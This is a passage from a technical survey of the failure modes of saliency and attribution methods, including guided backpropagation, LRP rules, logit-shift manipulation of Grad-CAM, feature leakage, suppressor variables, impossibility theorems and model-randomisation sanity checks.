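An all-zero reference is not neutral either, because its meaning depends on how the pixels are encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that make identical predictions on handwritten digits, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second, so integrated gradients with a zero reference produced different maps for the two networks. Using a black image as the reference for both removed the difference.

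Sarpong and Commey describe several alternative references, including the average input, a blurred copy of the image and random samples from the training data. Averaging over several references prevents any one colour from always scoring zero. In the table, averaging over the two references gives the corner a score of −1.5 without the watermark and +1.5 with it. Sarpong and Commey argue that every choice involves assumptions and that researchers should report the reference they used.

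### Guided backpropagation and the copied image

Guided backpropagation produces unusually sharp maps. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows that much of this sharpness comes from the photograph. The paper analyses a small convolutional network with random filters, a ReLU and random output weights. Because this network has learned nothing, a map of what it learned should look like noise.

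Each filter $w$ that fires on an image patch $y$ sends back a copy of itself, multiplied by its output weight $V$. If all the weights are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(V)] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

The first average means that filters activated by a patch tend to resemble it, so their sum reproduces the patch. The plain gradient multiplies the filters by $V$, which is negative as often as positive, so the patches cancel into noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, which prevents this cancellation, so the map approximates the input regardless of which class it is meant to explain.

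This works best with many small filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that roughly a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units.

In a trained network, guided backpropagation copies the input image only partially. The convolutional layers of VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer image classifier, filter out patches without edges or other learned patterns, but this filtering barely depends on the class. Nie and colleagues made a tiny change to a picture of a panda that switched the prediction to "busby", a fur hat. The guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same, although the plain gradient changed greatly.

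A watermark with sharp edges may therefore show up in the map whether or not the model uses it as evidence for "horse". DeconvNet, an older method that also discards negative signals on the way back, behaves similarly in networks with max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest activation in each small area. Nie and colleagues don't offer a corrected version of either method. The plain gradient responds to the class but is much noisier.

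### Rules that lose the later layers

Many variants of LRP use the $z^+$ rule, which distributes relevance using only the positive contributions to each unit. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that this rule makes the map nearly independent of a deep network's later layers.

Under this rule, each layer $l$ multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z_l^+$ with no negative entries. If $v$ is the vector that selects the class, the map is

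$$Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\,v$$

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of this kind approaches a rank-one matrix, which has the form $C = c\gamma^{\top}$. For any $v$,

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^{\top}v) = \lambda c$$

The class affects only the number $\lambda$, which sets the scale and sign of the map. Software usually rescales maps before displaying them, so the pattern a reader sees is always $c$.

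The proof has a geometric explanation. The columns of the first matrix contain no negative numbers, so they all point into the same quadrant and form a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces them with positive mixtures of themselves, which lie inside the cone. The cone therefore narrows with each layer until all the columns point almost the same way. For example, let every layer have the matrix

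$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and start with $(1, 0)$ for "horse" and $(0, 1)$ for "car". After one layer, the two maps are $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. After three, they are $(0.504, 0.496)$ and $(0.496, 0.504)$.

To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues passed two random relevance vectors back from a late layer and compared their directions. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the vectors reached a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of at least 0.99 under nearly every modified rule they tested. On one image, the $z^+$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because images in standard datasets usually show only one kind of object.

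The theorem covers deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and the LRP variant that keeps only positive contributions. In the experiments, PatternAttribution and the common LRP setting that subtracts some negative relevance ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$) also converged. Randomising the later layers barely changes the maps from these methods. Basic LRP avoids this problem because it is equivalent to gradient times input.

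The one modified rule that passed was DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input. It keeps positive relevance $r^+$ and negative relevance $r^-$ separate, but lets each feed the other. Leaving out a mask, the positive part one layer down is

$$W^{+\top} r^+ + W^{-\top} r^-$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold the positive and negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the mixing prevents convergence. They suggest that other methods should also pass back negative relevance.

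Earlier fixes were less successful. One uses basic LRP in the final layers and a modified rule in the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, the final layers could then brighten or dim whole areas of the map, but not change the details within them. Another fix subtracts the map for the other classes, which makes the result more sensitive to the class but doesn't stop the convergence.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that the two theories are too narrow. The image-recovery theory doesn't cover LRP and the rank-one theory doesn't cover guided backpropagation, yet the two methods produce similar maps. Zheng and colleagues trace both to the removal of negative terms, which increases the map's alignment with the input:

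$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{\langle R, x\rangle}{\|R\|\,\|x\|}$$

where $R$ is the map. They extend the image-recovery result from Gaussian weights to any zero-mean weights that favour no direction.

They also interpret these maps more favourably, as showing the input information the model uses in its decision rather than a score for each input. Even then, the maps are unsuitable for measuring a factor's effect, because they don't measure how much the watermark added to the output.

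### A shift that softmax cancels

Most classifiers turn their raw scores, or logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount $g(x)$ to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, even if $g$ depends on the image, because it multiplies the softmax numerator and denominator by the same factor, $e^{g(x)}$. But Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that it also adds $\nabla g$ to the gradient of each logit, and $\nabla g$ can be almost anything.

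Suppose $z_{\text{horse}} = 2x_1$ and $z_{\text{car}} = 0$, and we add $10x_2$ to both, where $x_2$ is the watermark. The gradient of the horse logit changes from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 10)$, so the watermark now seems to matter most, although it doesn't change either class's probability. A paired test that uses the logit as its output won't detect the problem, because adding the watermark raises both the horse logit and the watermark's integrated-gradients score by 10, so the map scores perfectly for place, direction and size.

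In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-16, by adding to every logit ten times the total activation in the upper-left position of the last pooling layer. The predictions stayed exactly the same, but the Grad-CAM maps for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog all moved to the upper-left corner. Further training wouldn't remove the added term, because it doesn't affect the training loss. Lerma and Lucas made this change deliberately. They think a similar shift could arise by accident, but their experiment doesn't show that it does.

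Their remedy is to explain the probability instead of the logit, but this can bring saturation back. With two classes, the slope of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of $z_1 - z_2$, and at $p = 0.999$ that factor is about 0.001. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that the gradient of the loss is also close to zero for confident predictions, so noise can swamp it. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids both problems, since the shift cancels and softmax isn't involved, but it requires choosing a comparison class.

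Logit gradients often look sensible, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also acts as a rough model of what images in its class look like. The gradient of the horse logit would then show what makes a picture more like a typical horse photograph, which may differ from what separates horses from cars.

To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One training penalty brought this implicit image model closer to the real data and made the gradients better at finding pixels that could be replaced without hurting accuracy. Another penalty pushed the image model away from the data and made the gradients worse at finding them. Gradients from the networks trained with the first penalty also found such pixels for an ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. This suggests that the gradients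 partly reflect the data rather than the particular model, although smoother gradients may also just contain less noise.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. When people can't avoid them, they recommend training the network with the first penalty or with one that keeps gradients small. In their experiment, the first penalty lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%, and the second lowered it to 76.6%.

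### Feature leakage

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found that an input gradient can highlight a location that matters only in other images. They built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which each image has two blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the class. The signal block is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

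Shah and colleagues' networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the null block changed almost no predictions. Yet the gradients marked both the digit and the null block. When the researchers put the digit at the top of every image, the gradients marked only the top block. They call this effect feature leakage because the places where the digit appears in other images leak into the map for this one.

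They also prove a version of the result for a simplified dataset, in which one of the first $d/2$ positions contains the signal and the rest contain only noise. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, they show that some classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes has a gradient that is equally large at all of the first $d/2$ positions and zero elsewhere. With ten positions, such a network in effect adds up the first five. If the signal is in the third, the relevant part of the input is $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$, but the gradient there is $(k, k, k, k, k)$.

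Multiplying by the input would fix this small example, because the other four inputs are zero, but it doesn't help on BlockMNIST, where the null block isn't blank. Integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, occlusion and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) all marked the null block, and on one network LRP sometimes marked only the null block.

The gradient measures sensitivity correctly, because drawing a digit in the null block could change the output, but it misleads someone who wants to know what mattered in this image. The occlusion result also suggests that the null block may not be completely irrelevant to the model. Occlusion scores measure changes in the output, so covering parts of the block must have changed it at least slightly, even if the predicted class stayed the same.

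Leakage also complicates the choice of scoring region. If a watermark can appear in either of two corners, a region that covers both will count credit leaked to the empty corner as correct. Scoring each corner separately would reveal the leakage.

Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to make it fail, largely removed the leakage, except with LRP on an 18-layer ResNet. But adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images in their standard benchmarks. It also produces a different model, so it can't correct the map of a model already in use.

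### Masks that reroute the computation

Some methods search for a mask that keeps the class score high while replacing the rest of the image with a plain colour. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show that the masked image can produce the same answer through different internal features, which they call pathway rerouting. A high score on the masked image therefore does not guarantee that the kept pixels mattered to the original prediction.

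One optimiser finds a nested series of masks, each keeping a different fraction of the image, and averages them into a map. Its developers scored each map by restoring pixels in order of importance and averaging the class probability along the way. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the optimiser scored 0.729 with VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet50. The best existing methods they tested scored 0.487 and 0.566.

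To see whether the model was still using the same features, they found the late-layer channels (grids of activations) whose removal at least halved the class probability on the original image. They then removed those channels and repeated the scoring. If $A$ is the score with the network intact and $A_{-S}$ the score without the channels, the fraction that survives is

$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

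For the optimised masks, $\rho$ was 0.79 with VGG16 and 0.82 with ResNet50, so most of the score didn't depend on the features behind the original prediction. For the existing methods in the main comparison, $\rho$ was between 0.36 and 0.46. Removing the same number of random channels left the score almost intact.

The optimiser could also get the network to predict a requested class from an all-black image, which contains no evidence for any class. This worked for 93% to 100% of the requested classes, depending on the convolutional network. A mask can therefore create evidence through its own shape, so a high output score doesn't show that the selected pixels drove the original prediction.

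Rerouting doesn't affect every optimised mask to this degree. Extremal perturbation, an older method of this type, had $\rho$ values of 0.37 and 0.41, similar to Grad-CAM's. Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. Its strictest version reduced $\rho$ to 0.36 and 0.42 and almost eliminated the black-image predictions. The scores fell to 0.512 and 0.590 but were still above those of the existing methods.

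The results are less clear for DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Zhang and McMillan removed patches instead of channels for this model, and $\rho$ was 0.453 for the unconstrained masks and 0.467 for a version of LRP designed for transformers. The black-image test still separated the two kinds of mask, with success rates of 99.5% without ClipGrad and 0.1% with it.

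## What proofs say about the limits of attribution maps

The faults described so far belong to particular methods, so a better method might avoid them. Other limits follow from properties that people want a method to have. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves such a limit for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. For SHAP, completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Linearity means that the attribution of a sum of functions is the sum of their attributions.

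If the model could be any function from a moderately rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet, a map from such a method may predict the model's behavior no better than random guessing. This applies to questions such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and what a person should change to get a different decision.

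### One map, three models

Suppose $x_2$ is now the strength of a watermark, from 0 to 1, and we explain a photograph of a horse with a half-strength watermark, $x = (1, 0.5)$. The model is $f = 2x_1 + g(x_2)$, where $g$ is one of three functions made of straight segments:

| Model | $g(0)$ | $g(0.4)$ | $g(0.5)$ | $g(0.6)$ | $g(1)$ | Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
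| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | (2, 1) |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | (2, 1) |

Making the watermark slightly stronger raises the output in model A, lowers it in model B and leaves it unchanged in model C. But integrated gradients gives the watermark an attribution of $g(0.5) - g(0) = 1$ in all three, so nobody could tell from the map which model produced it.

SHAP can't distinguish the models either. It compares $g(0.5)$ with the average of $g$ over the training photographs. If a quarter of those photographs have a full-strength watermark and the rest have none, independently of the horse, the average is 0.5 for every model, and the watermark's score is also 0.5. With other training data the averages might differ between models, but one could adjust $g$ at watermark strengths far from 0.5 until they matched again.

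The general proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and adjusts the model elsewhere until the map has the desired scores. This requires a model class flexible enough to allow the adjustment, and a reference or training distribution that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the construction to groups of pixels, so adding up the scores in a region doesn't avoid the problem.

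To state the result formally, let $H_0$ and $H_1$ be two sets of models that behave differently near $x$, such as those whose output falls when the watermark gets stronger and those whose output rises. A rule $T$ reads the map $a(f)$ and answers "$H_1$" with probability $T(a(f))$. Its worst-case rates of correct answers are

$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in H_0}\big[1 - T(a(f))\big], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in H_1} T(a(f))$$

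and the theorem is that, for every rule,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

In the last step of the proof, if one model in each set has the same map $a$, the specificity is at most $1 - T(a)$ and the sensitivity is at most $T(a)$, so their sum is at most 1. Someone who ignores the map and answers "$H_1$" with a fixed probability $p$ gets a sum of exactly 1.

### What the theorem leaves open

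Both rates are worst cases over the whole model class, so we can't infer from the theorem how often trained networks behave like model B. Background knowledge can also make the map useful. If we knew that the model was linear, we could divide the watermark's score by its strength to get the correct slope, $1/0.5 = 2$, but we can't determine from the map alone whether the model is linear.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient at the watermark is 2 in model A, −2 in model B and 0 in model C, which correctly describes how each model responds to small changes there. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient works for describing such local behaviour when the neighbourhood is small enough. For larger changes it can fail badly, for example when the model's output saturates.

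One can also query the model directly. A single extra run with a watermark strength of 0.6 distinguishes all three models. Random edits can help answer broader questions, such as whether any mixture of small edits would make the score drop sharply. If a fraction $q$ of the possible edits has this effect, the chance that $n$ random tries all miss is $(1-q)^n$. With $q = 0.05$, 59 tries bring that chance below 5%, so the search need not take more computation than one integrated-gradients map.

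Bilodeau and colleagues therefore advise people to define the question concretely, after which repeated runs of the model can outperform more complex attribution methods. This requires having a question first. Someone who hasn't noticed the watermark won't know to query the model about it, but a map might draw their attention to it. They would then need to test their suspicion directly.

### When a map rules anything out

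In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation gives any information about a model's predictions on other inputs. This is a much weaker requirement than giving a correct answer to a chosen question.

Suppose we know that the model belongs to a class $\mathcal{F}$, and we see its output at $x_0$. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be the functions in the class that give this output, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ those that also give the same explanation. Now draw a random sample $S$ of inputs and compare the sets of outputs that the two groups of functions can produce on it. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

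$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

In other words, there must be some chance that the explanation excludes a pattern of predictions that was possible before.

The gradient of a linear model is informative because it determines the whole function once one output is known. But if the function may also have tiny wiggles, its gradient at one point can be anything, so knowing the gradient rules out nothing. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even with a limit on how steep the functions can be. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change.

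This agrees with the finding that gradients work in small neighbourhoods, because without a limit on curvature we can't know how small the neighbourhood must be. Suppose the slope is 3 and we increase the feature by 0.1. If the slope changes by at most 10 per unit, the output rises by between 0.25 and 0.35. If it can change by 1,000 per unit, the output could rise by as much as 5.3 or fall by as much as 4.7.

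SHAP uses model outputs further from the input, but Günther and colleagues find that it has a similar weakness. The scores from the independent version of SHAP at $x_0$ depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. Randomly drawn inputs almost never share a value with $x_0$ when features are continuous. A decision tree of unlimited depth can therefore produce any outputs on the sample, using regions so small that the SHAP scores stay the same. SHAP is uninformative for such trees, even when the model is a sum of one-feature trees and SHAP recovers each term exactly. It is informative for trees of limited depth, because they can't have enough regions to fit arbitrary outputs this way.

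Collecting more maps doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explained inputs. The proof assumes that these inputs are drawn at random, so it doesn't settle the case of a counterfactual pair, which an experimenter chooses so that nearly everything matches. It also covers only tabular data, and it counts a function as excluded only if the explanation rules it out with certainty, so an explanation could still make some functions much less likely. Günther and colleagues consider explanations useful for exploration and debugging, but they want high-stakes explanations to come with information about how complex or stable the model is.

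### The suppressor example

These proofs all concern what a map can show about the model's function. Separate work examines whether people can answer their questions with a map of that function. The main example is a suppressor, a feature that helps the model only by cancelling noise.

Let the label be $z = 1$ for a light-coloured horse and $z = -1$ for a dark one. The brightness of the coat in a photograph also depends on the lighting $\eta$, while a grey wall in the background reflects only the lighting:

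$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The wall is equally bright behind light and dark horses on average, so a model given only the wall's brightness would do no better than chance. But a linear model with weights $(1, -1)$ recovers the label perfectly, because $x_1 - x_2 = z$. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two equations, which come from earlier work by Haufe and others. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, and a model may still need age as an input because normal blood pressure changes with it.

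For a light horse in dim light, with $z = 1$ and $\eta = -0.5$, the input is $(0.5, -0.5)$ and the output is 1. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, so half of the credit goes to a wall that carries no information about the horse.

The wall's share can be larger still. Wilming and colleagues analyse a more general case in which the two features contain correlated noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio

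$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

With the variances used in the plots, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 gives a weight ratio of −1.01, so the uninformative feature has the larger weight in absolute value. The ratio's absolute value has no upper limit.

Most popular methods credit the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues list the gradient, LRP, integrated gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP among them. Conditional SHAP credits the wall because, although the wall alone doesn't change the expected label, it does once the coat's brightness is known. If the lighting follows a normal distribution with variance 1, conditional SHAP gives $(0.73, 0.27)$ in the example. Pixel flipping, a common test that removes features and measures the drop in performance, also treats the suppressor as important.

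### Should the wall get credit?

Wilming and colleagues propose, as a tentative definition, that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Haufe and colleagues call the corresponding demand on methods the statistical association property:

$$a_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } y \text{ are statistically dependent}$$

They defend it by looking at how people use maps. A doctor who sees credit on tissue unrelated to a disease may reject a model that is working well. An auditor who sees credit on a protected attribute, such as gender, may conclude that a model discriminates, when the model could be using the attribute to remove its influence from other features. A scientist may look for a link between age and a disease where none exists. Each of them treats the score as evidence about the world, which is a mistake when the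 feature is a suppressor.

An earlier paper from this line of work, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), acknowledges that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may vary greatly between fields. It recommends running simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

The opposing view is that the wall should get credit because brightening it alone changes the function's output. Sensitivity (a), one of the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues used for integrated gradients, formalizes this view. If an input and its reference differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. For example, the input $(0, -0.5)$ and the reference $(0, 0)$ differ only in the wall, and their outputs are 0.5 and 0. Sensitivity (a) requires credit for the wall and the statistical association property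 forbids it, so no method can satisfy both.

Requiring association with the label is also doubtful when features work only in combination. Suppose two independent coin flips determine the label, which is 1 when exactly one coin shows heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the label, so a method with the statistical association property would have to leave the map blank, even for a model that uses both coins and is always right.

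Wilming and colleagues do describe one approach that gives the suppressor nothing. For linear models, it scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, f) = \mathrm{Var}(z) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_2, f) = \mathrm{Cov}(\eta, z) = 0$$

But this score would also assign importance to features that the model ignores. If every photograph had a caption stating the horse's colour, and the model gave the caption a weight of zero, the caption's covariance with the output would still be 1. The score measures how features vary with the output, so it is useful for learning about the data but can't show which features the model relies on.

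Haufe and colleagues agree that a faithful description of the function can credit suppressors, but they object that such a description doesn't serve the purposes people want explanations for. Crediting the wall is faithful to the function, but treating that credit as evidence about horses is an error.

### Several meanings of "zero importance"

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, suggest that many disagreements of this kind arise because people mean different things by an irrelevant feature. They define several notions and don't declare any of them correct. The suppressor gets different verdicts:

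| Notion | A feature is irrelevant if | Verdict on the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | changing it alone never changes the model's output | relevant |
| Marginal | it carries no information about the label by itself | irrelevant |
| Conditional | it adds no information once the other features are known | relevant |
| Risk-based | the best possible predictions are as good without it | relevant |
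| Causal | changing it in the world doesn't change the label | irrelevant |

The notions also differ when two features are exact copies. If the model averages them, both are functionally relevant, but each is irrelevant in the conditional sense because the other contains the same information.

Raskutti and colleagues generated data in ten ways, computed importance scores, and judged the same scores against each notion of an irrelevant feature. In data with pairs of nearly identical features, integrated gradients credited both members of each pair, which was right under the functional and marginal notions but wrong under the conditional, risk-based and causal ones. A method's standing on a benchmark can therefore depend on which features the benchmark counts as irrelevant.

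The proofs also show that a feature can score zero and still affect the output. Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that has no effect along the path from the reference, but it also gives zero to a feature that raises the output along one part of the path and lowers it by the same amount along another.

A nonzero score can mislead too. According to *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025), SHAP can rank features that have no influence on a prediction above those that have the most. This can happen with a small model that returns 1 for any photograph with a horse. Without a horse, it returns 2 if there is a watermark and −2 if there isn't. Suppose horses and watermarks each appear independently in half of the training photographs.

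In a photograph with both a horse and a watermark, removing the watermark doesn't change the output, while removing the horse changes it from 1 to 2. Yet SHAP gives the horse 0 and the watermark 0.5. Starting from the average output of 0.5, learning about the horse first raises the expected output by 0.5, and learning about it second lowers it by 0.5, so its contributions average to 0. Learning about the watermark raises the expected output by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, which averages to 0.5. These scores are correct under SHAP's definition, but the definition also takes into account photographs without horses, where the watermark does affect the output.

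### Consequences for tests that change a factor

A paired test would expose the mismatch in this last model. When we add a watermark to a photograph of a horse, the output stays at 1, so the factor effect is zero. But the watermark's SHAP score rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the horse's falls from 1 to 0. The scores still sum to 0.5, as completeness requires, but credit has shifted from the horse to the watermark, which had no effect on the output for this pair.

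The impossibility theorem doesn't undermine such a test, because the test measures the factor's effect by running the model. But the theorem does limit what we can conclude from a pass. In models A, B and C, adding a half-strength watermark to a clean photograph raises both the output and the watermark's integrated-gradients score by 1. All three pass perfectly, yet they respond differently to a slightly stronger watermark. Testing several strengths would reveal the difference, but the agreement between score and output would still apply only to the range of strengths and the kinds of photographs tested.

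Additive models, which sum a separate term for each feature, are also too easy a test. On these models, a method such as integrated gradients with a fixed reference always matches the factor effect, because completeness allows no other result. Pairs in which the factor interacts with something else in the picture are a harder test, because completeness then fixes only the sum of the attributions.

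For a suppressor, the result depends on what exactly the experimenter changes. Starting with the light horse in dim light, we can brighten the wall alone or turn up the lights in the whole scene:

| Photograph | Input | Output | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Wall brightened alone | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Lights turned up | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 | (1.5, −0.5) |

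Brightening the wall alone lowers both the output and the wall's score by 1. Turning up the lights brightens the wall by the same amount but also brightens the coat, so the output doesn't change. The wall's score again falls by 1, while the coat's rises by 1. A test that scored only the wall would count this as a failure, although the map correctly describes two effects that cancel. To avoid this mistake, the test has to score everything the edit changes. Editing only the wall keeps the scored region small, but the wall and the horse then seem to be under different lights, and the resulting photograph may be off-distribution for the model.

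## Tests that randomise the model or its labels

A map that describes a model should change when the model changes. This is a much weaker requirement than factor-aligned change, but one can test it without knowing which factors the model uses. The test destroys what the model has learned, recomputes the map for the same image and compares the two maps.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests, one that randomises the model's weights and one that randomises its training labels. The weight test is still widely used. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of fidelity.

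### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test replaces learned weights with random numbers. The cascading form randomises layers cumulatively from the output layer down, until the whole network is untrained. Another form randomises one layer at a time and keeps the rest as trained.

The label test keeps the architecture and the training procedure but shuffles the labels of the training images, so the network can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to more than 95% accuracy on the training images, while accuracy on new images stayed at chance. If a map looks the same for this network and for one trained on the real labels, it can't show how the images relate to the labels.

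The weight test mainly used Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, and randomised it in 17 steps. It also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The label test used only the small networks.

They compared maps with four measures:

- Spearman's rank correlation of the signed scores
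- the same correlation after taking absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges

To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps with random noise. The average similarities were all within 0.005 of zero, so a high value means that two maps have something in common. That similarity may come from the image rather than the model, because both maps were made from the same image.

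The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In one example, the guided backpropagation map of a bone X-ray was nearly identical for a trained network and one with entirely random weights, which fits the finding that this method partly copies the image. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results on photographs because the rank correlation fell quickly but the maps still looked like the photographs.

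Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, and a tiny network shows how edges can get in. It slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. Inside a uniform area, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern differs, so the edge appears in the map even if $w$ is random.

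Passing these tests establishes little. A method that fed the network's weights into a random-number generator and displayed the resulting noise would pass both, because its maps would change completely with the weights or the training labels, but the maps would be useless. Failing should be more informative, since a map that doesn't depend on a model can't help anyone debug it. However, several researchers objected that a method can fail for reasons unrelated to the method itself.

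### Signs, zeros and the input multiplier

The earliest objection was to a workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). The paper reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps, both by eye and by rank correlation, and suggested that low-level image features dominate the maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) published a reply that adds *A Note about* to the start of that title. They traced the result for integrated gradients on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

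One was to count pixels that can't get any credit. About 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black reference all those pixels score zero. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the pixels score zero in both maps, and that the other scores are positive and unrelated. In a large image, the rank correlation is then about

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

which is 0.86 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $p = 0.8$. So two maps with nothing in common except black pixels look almost identical by this measure.

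The other choice was to take absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but kept the absolute values, the correlation levelled off at about 0.4. They got nearly the same correlation, 0.424, when they multiplied the image by two different random vectors and compared the products, so the remaining correlation came from the input multiplier. With signed scores the correlation fell to zero, even with the black pixels included. In signed pictures, parts of a digit "8" flipped from positive to negative as they randomised the network.

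*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* later responded to this by reporting rank correlations both with and without absolute values. The two sides were partly measuring different things. The signed values depended on the model, but people mostly look at pictures, and a picture of absolute values can hide that dependence. Sundararajan and Taly agree that displays need more work and say they have not shown integrated gradients to be trustworthy.

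Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed integrated gradients with and without the multiplier $x_i - r_i$ to isolate its effect. On an Inception network, maps without the multiplier began to look random once randomisation reached the third layer from the top. Their SSIM with the original map was about half that of the maps with the multiplier. Rank correlation barely differed between the two versions, because it dropped to near zero for both as soon as the last layer was randomised.

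On text, the multiplier made little difference. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Each word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Positive and negative terms largely cancel in the sum, which removes most of the input's pattern. With or without the multiplier, the median cosine similarity after randomisation was near zero. A method's failure on photographs therefore doesn't carry over to text.

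They recommend looking at maps with and without the multiplier. This is a useful diagnostic, but maps without the multiplier lose completeness, so their size can no longer be checked exactly.

### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounds the weight test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the map of a random network that responds to strokes will highlight the digit, and so will a correct map of a trained network. The two maps therefore agree even though the attribution method isn't at fault.

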